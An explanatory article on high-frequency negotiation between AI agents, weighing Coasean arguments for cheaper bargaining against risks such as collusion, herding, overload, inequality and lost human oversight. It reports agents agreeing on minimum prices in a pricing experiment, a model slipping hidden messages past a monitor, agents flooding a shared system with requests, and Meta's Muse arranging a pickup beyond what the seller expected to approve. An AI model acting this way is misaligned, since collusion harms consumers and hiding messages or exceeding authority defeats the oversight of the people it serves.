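# High-frequency negotiation between AI agents: better deals for users or new kinds of failure

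## What high-frequency negotiation between AI agents means

High-frequency negotiation is bargaining between AI agents at a pace and volume that people could not follow offer by offer. An AI agent is a program that carries out instructions from a person or firm on its own, which can include reading messages, writing replies, comparing prices and paying. These agents generally run on large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so they can haggle in ordinary English with the other side. An agent's user is the person or firm it bargains for (economists would say its principal). It is not yet clear whether users would gain from such bargaining, and the answer depends a good deal on what "fast" means.

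### How an agent bargains

A user first tells the agent what to buy or sell, how far it may go on price, and perhaps what negotiating style to use. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, employees let the company's model Claude trade their belongings for them. Each employee was interviewed for less than ten minutes, and the answers became standing instructions for that person's agent. Once it has instructions, an agent looks for a partner by posting a listing or answering one. The two sides then exchange offers and counteroffers until one accepts or gives up.

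The effect of an agent's acceptance depends on how much authority the user has given it. Some agents must bring the terms back for approval, while others can close the deal themselves, and the user then has to honour terms that no person has reviewed. The agents in Project Deal closed deals without consulting anyone during the bargaining or getting approval at the end, though Anthropic added that agents in the real world should not work that way.

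An agent given short instructions misses much of what its user wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which employees' agents traded books, each participant chatted with Claude for about five minutes and also ranked ten books by interest. The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. That is a decent result for a five-minute chat, but it also means that an agent can bargain well for something its user doesn't especially want.

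Economists call the limit on price a reservation price: the most a buyer would pay, or the least a seller would accept. Suppose the seller of a used bicycle would accept as little as $40 and a buyer would pay up to $100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. The $60 difference is the surplus, the gain that the deal creates, and the price determines how they split it. At $65, the seller gains $25 and the buyer $35; at $90, the seller gains $50 and the buyer $10. If the seller wanted at least $110, there would be no surplus, and bargaining over the price could not produce a deal that both should accept.

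A real exchange in Project Deal went roughly like this. One agent said it was looking for a bicycle and could spend up to $100, revealing its user's limit before bargaining began. Another agent offered a ten-year-old folding bicycle for around $75. The buyer's agent pointed to the repairs the bicycle needed and offered $55, the seller's agent proposed $65, and they agreed on that price.

### Three meanings of "faster"

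Making this haggling a thousand times faster could mean quicker replies, more offers per deal, or more deals, and each would affect the bicycle negotiation differently.

Quicker replies shorten the wait between offers without changing their sequence. Suppose the buyer spends $5 a day on bus fares until the bicycle arrives. If each side takes a day to answer and the haggling lasts three days, waiting costs the buyer $15 and reduces the $60 gain to $45. When replies take a second, the buyer keeps nearly all of the $60. Quick replies also weaken a seller who knows about the bus fares and delays answering to put pressure on the buyer. With replies every second, that pressure mostly disappears.

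With more offers per deal, the two agents might exchange three hundred proposals instead of three. If they are negotiating only over price, the extra offers cannot enlarge the surplus. They can keep the agents from walking away at $60 and $62 when a deal was possible, but beyond that they only move money from one user to the other. Negotiating over other terms can increase the surplus. Suppose the seller has a lock that is worth $5 to the seller and $20 to the buyer. Including it in the deal adds $15 to the surplus, and an agent with time for hundreds of proposals is more likely to discover this, or to find the right pickup day or who should pay for the new tyre. But offers also reveal information to the other side. An agent that keeps raising its offer by fifty cents, for example, signals that it will go higher.

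More deals can mean negotiating with many partners at once. Suppose the buyer's agent writes to two hundred people selling bicycles, and one offers a bicycle as good as the original seller's for $50. The buyer now has no reason to pay the original seller more than $50, so the buyer's reservation price in that negotiation drops from $100 to $50, leaving a surplus of $10 to divide. This can happen even if nobody replies faster and the original pair exchange no extra offers. The seller's agent can likewise raise the seller's reservation price by contacting two hundred buyers.

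High-frequency negotiation can also mean that agents renegotiate the same deal repeatedly. For example, the agents settle on $65 for the bicycle at noon, a new buyer bids $80 at one o'clock, and the seller's agent reopens the terms before anyone has collected it. The bargaining then no longer involves only two users, because each new price gives other agents a reason to revise theirs.

These speeds can vary independently. A marketplace could limit an agent to one message per seller per hour but let it bargain with a thousand sellers at once. Another could allow replies within a millisecond but only one final offer from each side. So a finding about faster replies may not apply when an agent contacts everyone at once.

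### Where the term comes from

The phrase "high-frequency negotiation" comes from *Virtual Agent Economies*, a September 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The paper's wider subject is the "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another, and how far trouble there could spread to the human economy.

The term is modeled on high-frequency trading, in which computer programs buy and sell shares or similar assets in fractions of a second. The programs react to market signals faster than any person could, often to profit from small price differences that last only moments.

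Tomašev and colleagues think it plausible that, if most people have an assistant that can negotiate for them, users will come to prefer negotiation at "a higher and higher frequency", because each of them wants the best deal. More frequent negotiation uses more computing and energy, which they suggest could be seen as effort that goes into "preference alignment and consensus building". They add that high-frequency negotiation may become as important to future societies as high-frequency trading is today, and they also warn of sudden crashes and a widening gap between users with strong agents and users with weak ones.

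An earlier example in the paper illustrates the consensus reading. Two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date through a third agent. One user cares about the beach, the other about public transport. One assistant gives up some of its user's wishes in return for a payment from the other, and can then spend that payment on a request that matters more to its user. Extra rounds of bargaining help here because the users want different things to different degrees, and the agents have to discover those differences.

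The bicycle is a harder case for that reading. When only the price is left to settle, every dollar the buyer's agent wins is a dollar the seller loses. More bargaining therefore cannot get both users "the best deal", and two agents that use ever more computing to haggle over the last $10 are building very little consensus. How well the description fits depends on how much there is to trade besides money. The prediction is a conjecture of a few sentences, with no model or experiment to support it. It is also unclear which kind of speed users would come to prefer. Tomašev and colleagues write of frequency in one place and of an "increased volume of interactions" shortly after, which could equally mean more offers per deal or more deals.

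The analogy with share trading also has limits. Shares in a company are interchangeable, so any seller who accepts the price can fill an order to buy one. A used bicycle has its own defects and a single owner, so a buyer who wants it has to deal with that owner. Another difference, which Tomašev and colleagues point out, is that trading programs are far simpler than the agents they have in mind.

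### What exists in late 2026

Agents that shop for people are now ordinary consumer products. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, personal assistants in ChatGPT that act without waiting for a prompt. They were initially available to Pro subscribers, and on 2 December OpenAI added them to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot will notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less and, with the user's approval, start a refund request. Plus subscribers in the United States also get Wallet, which completes purchases with the user's approval.

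Meta's Muse goes further toward bargaining. Meta announced it on 8 September 2026 as an agent that books, buys, negotiates and pays with the user's card, and later that month it was at the top of the App Store, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026). *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) describes two safeguards. A separate system called Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet, lets low-risk tasks through and stops to ask the user before anything consequential. Each user's agent also runs on its own isolated virtual machine, so agents cannot reach each other. Meta isolated the agents for security, but this also leaves two Muse agents with no direct way to bargain with each other.

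Approval steps limit how fast agents can close deals. Agents can trade offers quickly, but if a person has to confirm the purchase, the deal waits until that person checks their phone. Users can loosen that control without quite realising it. Kinchlow (2026) reported in *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address* that in late September, Muse gave a Facebook Marketplace buyer a seller's address and arranged a deal, and the buyer turned up unexpectedly. The seller, Matt Robb of Toronto, had a standing setting that let Muse answer messages, but he had expected another request for approval before any visit, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Robb was out, and the buyer waited about twenty minutes for a keyboard before leaving without it. Although this was a single, slow deal, Robb still learned of it too late.

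Large firms have gone further than consumers in letting software close deals. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI to negotiate more supplier contracts than any human team could handle, and the terms are binding, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). The speed here lies in the number of deals completed. Some other corporate agents hardly speed up negotiation. The data company Cribl uses an agent from the procurement startup Zip to read its contracts, work out where it may be overpaying and draft ordinary emails asking vendors for lower prices, The Information reported.

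Developers are also still working out what an agent owes its user. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome for the other side. According to Colliander's summary of the report, *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), the company has considered having the user sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It is also weighing how often an agent should check back during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". A Chinese account of the same report, 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), adds that Anthropic is studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper. In April it had written in Project Deal that policy and legal frameworks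 for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet".

An agent that consults its user after every offer can negotiate only as fast as the user responds. If it never consults the user, it can bargain as fast as its hardware allows, but it must rely entirely on the instructions it received at the start.

High-frequency negotiation in the full sense needs an agent on both sides, so none of this qualifies. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes assistant agents, which act for consumers, from service agents, which act for businesses. Its survey of the field in May 2025 found few public products designed to interact with other agents. Many assistants pointed and clicked on websites as a person would. Websites built for people generally show a form to fill in and a list price, the price a seller offers to anyone who does not bargain, with no way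 to haggle. Technical standards for connecting agents already existed, including Google's Agent2Agent protocol, but Rothschild and colleagues expected market forces to decide how far companies would let their agents talk to outsiders.

Products had advanced by late 2026, but these accounts document no live market in which agents bargain with each other at high frequency. The closest examples are experiments. Project Deal had agents on both sides and real goods, but it ran for only one week among one company's staff, on an office messaging channel where the agents acted in random order. MIT researchers ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, but in a competition rather than a market. Two companies could let their procurement agents bargain with each other without announcing it, so undocumented cases may exist.

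Predictions about high-frequency negotiation therefore rely on bargaining theory, experiments and older markets where computers already trade or set prices. People who start from this material have reached three views. The most hopeful is that speed serves users, because agents that can put more offers to more partners at almost no cost will find deals that people would have missed. The second is that speed brings new kinds of failure: agents that keep prices high together, markets that crash before anyone can step in, and harm to people who had no part in the deal. The third is that the rules on timing, such as how often a market accepts offers and whether it handles them singly or in batches, matter more than how fast the agents are.

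## The case that faster negotiation gets users better deals

The hopeful view is that AI agents could make deals that people skip because arranging them is too much trouble. Users should gain from having agents bargain far more often than people do if the agents can arrange these deals with almost no effort, know what their users want, find terms that suit both sides, and stay loyal to their users.

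The fullest version of this case is Seb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote it in a personal capacity. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues reach some of the same conclusions, with more reservations, in *The Coasean Singularity*. *Scaling Trust* (2026) is a plan by ARIA, a British government research funder, to pay for the security tools that negotiating agents would need, and it borrows one of its main examples from Krier. All three argue from economic theory and imagined cases rather than trials, and Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as "an empirical question".

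### Deals that cost more to arrange than they are worth

Suppose someone likes to use a leaf blower at eight on Saturday mornings. The owner would wait until ten for as little as $5, and the neighbour would pay up to $8 for the two extra hours of quiet, so waiting would leave them $3 better off in total. But finding a time to talk, agreeing on a payment and checking that the blower stays off might take $20 worth of their time. Bargaining would then leave them $17 worse off overall, so they don't bargain, and the noise continues at eight.

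Economists call that $20 a transaction cost, meaning the time, money and effort of finding a partner, bargaining and enforcing the deal. In a 1960 article, *The Problem of Social Cost*, Ronald Coase examined what would happen without such costs. If the owner has a right to make noise, the neighbour pays between $5 and $8 for quiet. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the owner would have to offer at least $8 for an early start worth only $5, and so waits until ten. The blower starts at ten either way, and the law affects only whether the neighbour pays. The Coase theorem is the general claim that costless bargaining leads to the arrangement with the largest total gain, whoever holds the right at the start. Schlag (2013) notes that Coase credited that formulation to another economist, George Stigler. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Coase concluded that a great deal of legislation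 would be pointless if transaction costs were zero.

Coase did not think bargaining was costless. Medema writes in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (2020) that Coase never set out to offer a theorem, and that he used costless bargaining as a convenient fiction to show what was wrong with how economists then treated externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside a deal. Coase's aim, he wrote in a passage quoted in *The Real Coase Theorems*, "was not to describe what life would be like in such a world".

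Once bargaining costs $20 again, the law matters. If the owner has the right to make noise, the blower starts at eight and the $3 gain is lost, but if the neighbour has the right to quiet, the morning is quiet without any bargaining. Krier accepts that the theorem is a benchmark rather than a description. He argues that high transaction costs have left societies with blunt rules, such as closing a street to all traffic, and that AI can now lower those costs enough for people to bargain instead.

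### Cutting the cost to cents

An agent that settled the leaf-blower dispute for five cents would preserve $2.95 of the $3. Krier suggests that work that now costs $10,000 in legal fees might one day cost pennies in computing, since agents don't get tired or feel awkward about asking. Shahidi and colleagues reason that learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance are mostly human labour, which agents could do very cheaply. Tasks that were never worth a person's time would then become worth doing.

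Most of this case rests on the number of deals and the number of offers per deal. Quick replies matter less, and Shahidi and colleagues see one advantage in negotiating slowly. People settle early because their time is scarce, but an agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it can hold many negotiations at once and keep them open for months. Their example is an agent that starts bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027.

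In Krier's delivery truck example, agents do need to reply quickly, because they must settle the price before a vehicle reaches the corner. Every home on a street has an agent that broadcasts a price for putting up with diesel fumes, and the price is higher for a home with an asthmatic child. The truck's agent compares the total with the cost of driving around. ARIA imagines contracts over as little as £0.02 of pollution. If sixty homes each charged that, entry would cost £1.20, and a truck facing a £1.50 detour would pay and drive through. If one of the sixty charged 50p instead, the total would be £1.68 and the truck would go around. The agents would charge nothing to a neighbour in labour who needs the fastest route to hospital.

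The truck pays only because the example gives residents a right to clean air. If drivers have a right to use the street, residents must pay them to stay away. Krier agrees that the starting point determines who ends up richer. It can also change which deals happen, because a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute just because they need the cash. Krier proposes starting with the rights that centuries of court decisions have established and changing them democratically. On a podcast with Benzell and Fradkin, *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, Krier suggested that an 11 pm curfew could determine who pays. Before eleven, a neighbour who wants quiet would pay for it, and after eleven, whoever is having the party would pay. That works neatly where a curfew already exists, but households have no general right to charge passing trucks today. If bargaining began from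 existing rights, residents would be paying the truck until a legislature decided otherwise.

Cheap bargaining also makes deals cheap to reopen. Krier wants noise caps and kerb rules to adjust within seconds as conditions change, but a café that spends $30,000 on a terrace needs to know that the noise rules will last. Krier concedes that constantly renegotiating property rights would destroy the incentive to invest, and offers two replies. The first is that people could pay for stability, much as investors use options to put a price on volatility. The second is that agents would tend to settle on fixed rules because constant renegotiation is expensive even for very capable AI. The first reply is sound, and long leases already work that way. The second is hard to reconcile with the claim that bargaining will cost pennies.

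Someone then has to make the truck's owner pay. Krier proposes automated escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part, along with reputation systems and, as a last resort, the courts. A debt of £1.20 is too small to take to court, so nearly all enforcement would have to be automatic. ARIA has chosen to work on this problem and leave the AI industry to make agents capable and faithful. It wants to use cryptography and secure hardware to let agents make promises that others can check. For example, a lender's agent could prove that it had deleted a borrower's financial records. These tools are still at the research stage, and when Benzell and Fradkin asked about negotiation at scale for very little money, Krier called it "a big assumption".

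### Effort that shows how much people want something

Some of the effort that agents would remove is useful. A reader commenting on Krier's Cosmos Institute essay pointed out that overcoming a transaction cost can reveal a person's real preferences or abilities, and gave job applications as an example. If a good application takes three hours, people mostly write to employers they would like to work for, so an application is some evidence of interest. Once an agent can write five hundred overnight, it no longer is. Shahidi and colleagues make the same point about online markets: it makes sense for each applicant to use an agent, but together they overwhelm employers and make the right candidate harder to find.

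Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* simulates a market in which customers use AI agents to find contractors. The agents helped customers find better matches when few people used them. Once every customer had one, contractors received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare dropped by 88%. The percentages depend on how many messages the simulated contractors could handle, so they aren't forecasts for any real market. But the cause is general: agents made messages easier to send without increasing the attention available to read them. Adding prices, so that customers could show how strongly they wanted a particular contractor, recovered most of the loss.

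Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to reintroduce barriers deliberately, for instance by charging for each post. A fee is less wasteful than three hours of letter-writing because someone receives the money. But $5 means less to a rich applicant than to a poor one, so willingness to pay partly reflects wealth. A platform could instead limit each applicant to ten applications a month, which would make each application informative again. Either remedy would reduce the extra volume that made agents attractive.

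Sellers may also refuse to take part. Another commenter at the Cosmos Institute argued that a supplier could put the computing and messages needed to bargain with each consumer to better use, even if it might lose some customers to a competitor. For example, a hotel that offers everyone the same list price may have good reason to ignore ten thousand agents trying to haggle.

### What the agent knows about its user

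Quick, easy bargaining helps users only if the agent bargains for what they want. Krier imagines an agent that has learned, over many conversations, that its user will put up with loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, or would share a car to work if it added less than ten minutes. People rarely have time to tell a council or a shop details like these.

Shahidi and colleagues say this can fail because users can't spell out everything they want, or because agents misread what users do say. The difficulty grows with the number of things the user cares about. Someone selling a house cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer may care about the commute, schools, noise, layout and dozens of other things. Small errors in each of these add up.

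In the Strange Loop Canon simulation, matches improved when a language model read free text from customers instead of a standard form, and most of the benefit came from the reading rather than from follow-up questions. But the same essay cites a theoretical result by the economist Annie Liang that, when personality has enough dimensions, meeting just two people in person beats searching over infinitely many AI representations, because the errors in the representations outweigh the benefit of a wider search. More offers and more partners therefore cannot make up for an agent that has misunderstood its user.

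Very small deals leave little room for mistakes. Suppose the neighbour's agent believes that quiet is worth $8 when it is worth $4, and pays $6.50 for it. The neighbour loses $2.50, and since the owner valued the early start at $5, together they are $1 worse off than if nobody had bargained. A misunderstanding of that size is plausible, given how often the agents in Project Swap misjudged their users' taste in books. Shahidi and colleagues want agents to learn when to defer to the user, but each question takes up some of the user's attention. If that attention is worth 50 cents, asking about the leaf blower can be worthwhile, but asking about £0.02 of pollution is not.

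An agent that knows its user well also holds information that others want. Krier describes a health insurer's agent that looks at a person's eating habits and offers a discount if the person's own agent discourages sugary purchases. The insurer could also use the same records to justify a higher premium. As protection, Krier suggests cryptography that lets an agent prove a fact without revealing the data behind it.

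### Finding better packages

With more offers, agents can also improve the deal itself, by adding something to it, like the bicycle lock, or by trading one term against another. Suppose a workshop is selling a kitchen table. The price could be $800 to $1,000, and delivery could take one to five weeks. Each week sooner is worth $60 to the buyer and costs the workshop $15 in overtime. If the two sides split every difference, they agree on $900 and three weeks.

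Both sides can do better. The buyer's agent might offer $940 for delivery in two weeks. The buyer would pay $40 more for earlier delivery worth $60 to them, and the workshop would receive $40 for $15 of overtime. A further $35 for delivery in one week helps both again. At $975 and one week, each is $45 better off than under the split. The combined $90 gain comes from paying the workshop for faster delivery, which is worth more to the buyer than it costs the workshop. The holiday booking that Tomašev and colleagues describe works in a similar way, except that an agent that gives way there can spend the payment it receives on a different request.

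A person could find this deal in three emails. The case for agents is stronger when a deal has many terms, but hundreds or thousands of offers are useful mainly where those terms interact, for example if fast delivery is worthless unless the workshop also assembles the table. Ten interacting terms with five options each make nearly ten million possible packages to consider, far more than people would ever discuss. If the value of each term doesn't depend on the others, the agents can settle the terms one at a time and need to compare only fifty options.

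The search also reveals private information. If the workshop's agent works out that a week is worth $60 to the buyer, it can hold out for $1,000 with delivery in one week. The buyer still does better than under the even split, but only by $20, while the workshop gains $70. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to withhold information for this reason. They also suggest a solution for cases where asking a question is itself revealing, as when a job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave for fear of how it looks. If both sides commit their agents in advance to ask every legally permitted question and pass on only the relevant answers, asking no longer reveals anything about the applicant.

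### When a whole street has to agree

Bargaining becomes harder when one refusal can stop the deal. Krier imagines a developer who wants to put up an ugly building and needs the agreement of every homeowner nearby, so any one of them can demand an absurd sum. The proposed solution is a bargaining club in which each resident privately enters the least they would accept, software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same payment. Krier argues that residents then do best to be honest, because overstating their minimum risks losing the deal and doesn't get them a larger cheque.

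Entering an honest minimum is best for most residents, but not for the one whose minimum sets the price. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the developer would pay up to $150,000 in all. If everyone is paid equally, each must get $30,000 for all three to accept. If the third homeowner enters $50,000 instead, the total rises to $150,000, the developer accepts, and all three get $20,000 more. At $51,000 the deal collapses. Honesty is best for everyone if the developer first names a price per home and the residents' entries only decide whether they accept it, but then the club has no say over the price. The problem gets worse as more residents are involved, since economists have proved that deals needing many people's consent tend to fail when those people can keep their limits private. Faster agents would collect the entries sooner, but residents would still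 have a reason to inflate them.

Krier adds two safeguards against residents who name absurd prices. One is a recurring tax on whatever price a homeowner claims, so anyone who values a house at $10 million to block a building pays tax on $10 million. The other requires a group that vetoes a project to compensate the people who lose by it, such as renters who would have paid less with more homes available. These safeguards might well discourage holdouts, but Krier presents the club as voluntary, and a homeowner who means to refuse has no reason to join a scheme that charges for refusing. A government would have to impose it, which brings back some of the central control that bargaining was supposed to replace.

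### Whether competition keeps agents loyal

All of this assumes that the agent works for its user. Krier relies mainly on competition to ensure that, arguing that people will quickly leave an agent that serves someone else because switching will be very easy.

Users first have to notice that they got a worse deal, which is hard because they see only the price their agent got, not the price a better one would have got. Krier told Benzell and Fradkin that in Project Deal, people with less capable models did worse without realising it. An agent that quietly favoured a sponsor would be just as hard to catch. Shahidi and colleagues think that providers may give agents away and earn their money from advertising, as search engines do, which would give them a reason to favour sponsors.

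Platforms can limit the choice as well. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which a user takes from site to site, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's agent is convenient and knows the site well, but it may steer users toward what the platform wants to sell. LaMontagne reports in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* that in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily stopped the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon after allegations of unauthorized access. If large platforms can shut out other companies' agents, a user who dislikes the platform's agent has to give up the platform too. Shahidi told LaMontagne that either kind of agent could win out, and that the decisions will be hard to reverse once the defaults are set.

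A loyal agent may still bargain badly. Krier answers the worry about unequal agents by arguing that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and that governments or charities could provide vouchers for a basic agent, as they provide public defenders. The phone is a poor comparison because it works equally well whatever phone the other person has, whereas an agent's results in bargaining over price depend on how good the opposing agent is. Shahidi and colleagues note that if more computing makes an agent bargain better, its cost could rise with the stakes, so users who could pay would buy the most help for their largest deals. Krier told Benzell and Fradkin that people would still be better off than with no agent at all. He guessed that better models would bring diminishing gains, but admitted he had no evidence for that.

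## The case that speed brings new kinds of failure

Krier's case depends on each agent serving its user well. The main worry on the other side is that agents can each do what their users want and still produce disastrous results as a group. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, adding that developers rarely notice the problem because they test their systems one at a time. Krier is also one of the report's more than forty authors, though not all of them endorse every claim in it.

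Tomašev and colleagues worry that a crisis among agents could spread to the human economy. For example, if agents that book freight stopped accepting each other's offers for a day, lorries would stand idle and shops would miss deliveries. A separate currency for agents might contain some of the damage, but they expect agents to trade in the ordinary economy by default because no single company or government can separate the two. Hadfield and Koh are more tentative in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), presenting many of their concerns as questions for economists to study.

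These works support five claims: people cannot oversee such fast deals, constant contact helps sellers collude, similar agents can trigger reactions in each other, a high volume of deals turns a slight advantage in skill into a reliable profit, and outsiders have no say. Much of this already happens in markets, which raises the question of how much would be new.

### Deals nobody has time to check

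An agent can make thousands of decisions in an instant. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that people will often be unable to step in while agents trade, so any limits have to be in place beforehand. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) makes the same point about financial trading, where nobody can review a decision that must be made within a second.

Slower replies alone would not solve this. A person who needs twenty seconds to check a deal would need more than 55 hours to check 10,000 of them, however long the agents spent on each one.

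*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 systems that connect language models to options trading, where some positions can lose an unlimited amount. Seventeen could place orders without a person approving each one, and only three required approval for every order in every documented setup. Requiring approval controls how often an agent trades but does little to cap what a single order can lose.

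Competition could make this worse. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out that safety checks take computing power and time, so a careful agent may lose business to a careless one. Even people who have time to intervene may not use it. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

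Still, people have long delegated decisions. Shop owners don't review every sale, and company directors don't read every contract their buyers sign. They rely on spending limits and audits, which would work for agents too. It is harder to settle who answers for a bad deal, a problem Hadfield and Koh discuss at length. The law generally holds people responsible for what their representatives do within their authority, and seldom for what nobody could have foreseen. Both limits are hard to apply when the instruction is as open as "go make $1 million". There is also no registry linking an agent to someone the other side could sue. These legal problems exist at any speed, but a fast agent could make thousands of disputed deals before its user noticed the first.

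### Sellers in constant contact

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle for $50, and either could still make a profit at $40. A shop that cuts its price to $45 wins customers until the other shop responds. If that takes a week, the cut may be worth making. If the other shop's agent responds within a second, the cut wins almost no customers, and both shops earn more by staying at $50. Quick replies can therefore keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers, and there is some evidence that today's much simpler pricing software already has this effect.

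Hammond and colleagues warn that agents may learn to collude because it is advantageous, even if their developers never intended it. Agents that write ordinary English have more ways to signal to each other than software that only posts prices. In one experiment they describe, GPT-4, now a very old model, got hidden messages past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time.

Hadfield and Koh raise a possibility that seems closer to a new kind of failure. Rival shops might all buy their agents from one developer, which could profit by selling agents that are good at keeping prices up. The shops would not have to contact each other or even know why their margins had improved.

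*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment on collusion. Three to eight agents competed in a pricing game, each paying the same wholesale price of 10 and trying to maximise its own profit. In standard theory, customers go to the cheapest seller, so prices should fall nearly to 10. When the agents had a private channel, one argued against a price war in the first round, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they had no direct communication, they still used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

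Anthropic counts both results as collusion, but the second is weaker evidence because competing sellers with identical goods and costs should also end up charging the same price. The strength of that evidence depends on how far above 10 the price was, and Anthropic gives no figure. The experiment didn't vary the time between rounds, so it cannot show that speed causes collusion. It does suggest that a cartel needs little contact. Three rounds take most of a month if sellers change their prices weekly, but only a few seconds if agents change them every second.

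### Copies that react to each other

When people misjudge what something is worth, their errors partly cancel out. If a hundred buyers each misjudge a sofa's value by about $10, some too high and some too low at random, their average is off by only about $1. But a hundred copies of one agent reading the same reviews may all be $10 too high, which leaves their average $10 too high as well. Hadfield and Koh expect agents' errors to be more alike than people's because firms will use many copies of the same agent. The errors would be just as alike if the agents bargained slowly.

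Speed matters when agents' reactions trigger further reactions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a market such as household energy, with a few sellers and many shopping agents. The agents could all switch to the same cheap supplier within an hour. If that supplier has not bought enough power for them, it raises its price, they all leave, and the next supplier has the same problem. Feedback loops like this are familiar from high-frequency trading, where they contributed to the 2010 Flash Crash. According to the paper, the new risk is that they could become as fast and as large in other markets. A month's notice on every energy contract would prevent this particular loop.

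More capable agents may not be safer. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) replaced ordinary trading programs with language models in a simulated financial market. Prices came closer to the true value as more language models took part. But when the models shared the same information, the stabilising benefit disappeared, and misleading information could make the market less stable than one made up only of random traders. The more capable models also acted more alike.

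Anthropic found that its own agents also behaved alike. When thirty of them started work on a computer game at the same time, eighteen gave their separate copies of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test the agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players do best overall by cooperating but each can gain by betraying the others. They settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

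The closest test of high-frequency negotiation involved no prices. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that requested a slot thirty times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, more than 20,000 requests for each job accepted. The simulated contractors who were overwhelmed by messages from customers' agents had much the same problem. Overuse of a shared resource is an old problem, but many systems have no defence against it at this speed because no person could make thirty requests a second.

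Similar agents can push prices up by colluding or down through runaway reactions to each other. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), language models acting as sellers undercut each other until they were selling below cost. These simulations don't settle which would happen in a real market.

### A small edge, thousands of times over

Early tests suggest that stronger agents negotiate better deals than weaker ones. Tomašev and colleagues think this gap could matter more than differences in skill between people do now, because agents may interact much more often. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) add in *Agentic Inequality* that users will differ in how many agents they can afford to run.

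Splitting the same spending into more deals does not increase the loss, however. Suppose a household spends $10,000 a year through its agent and loses 2% of that to stronger agents. It loses $200 a year whether it makes 50 deals of $200, losing $4 on each, or 5,000 deals of $2, losing four cents on each.

The more deals two agents make, the less luck affects which one comes out ahead. Suppose the stronger agent gains an average of $0.20 per deal, with a standard deviation of $5. If the deals are independent, its average lead grows in proportion to the number of deals, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number.

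| Deals | Average lead | Typical swing from luck | Chance that the stronger agent is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20 | $50 | 66% |
| 1,000 | $200 | $158 | 90% |
| 10,000 | $2,000 | $500 | over 99.9% |

The weaker agent still has about one chance in three of being ahead after 100 deals, but practically none after 10,000. The lead rises to $2,000 here because the agents make a hundred times as many deals of the same size.

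The household can lose more than $200 only if its agent negotiates over more money or renegotiates the same terms. If shops dropped list prices and another $10,000 of its spending became negotiable, a 2% loss would total $400. Renegotiating the same terms could be worse. A $50 monthly phone bill that rose by 2% at each of twelve renegotiations would end up at about $63. But the household's agent can refuse to renegotiate unless the contract lets the phone company insist.

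Casinos and insurers have long made money from small average advantages, but it would be new for a household to face them across its ordinary shopping, a few cents at a time. A larger number of deals also makes the problem easier to catch. A 2% disadvantage is very hard to detect in 50 deals but fairly easy in 5,000, provided someone keeps records and knows what a fair price would have been.

Users may also try to gain an edge by making their agents stubborn. Hadfield and Koh note that it often helps to send a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than you are, and that an agent's preferences are, in theory, easier to choose than a person's. In the bicycle example, if the buyer's agent refuses to go above $60 and the seller's refuses to go below $80, there is no sale and the whole $60 surplus is lost. Faster offers wouldn't help, since neither agent is allowed to change its limit.

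*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) offers a good reply to the worry about inequality. It accepts that weaker agents lose predictably, but points out that agents could reduce the enormous power online platforms already have over their users. Sharp and colleagues likewise expect that widely available agents could compare prices and flag deceptive offers.

### People outside the deal

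Hammond and colleagues give an everyday example of harm to outsiders. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The user gets what they wanted, but all but one of the restaurants are holding a table for someone who isn't coming, and other diners find the town fully booked.

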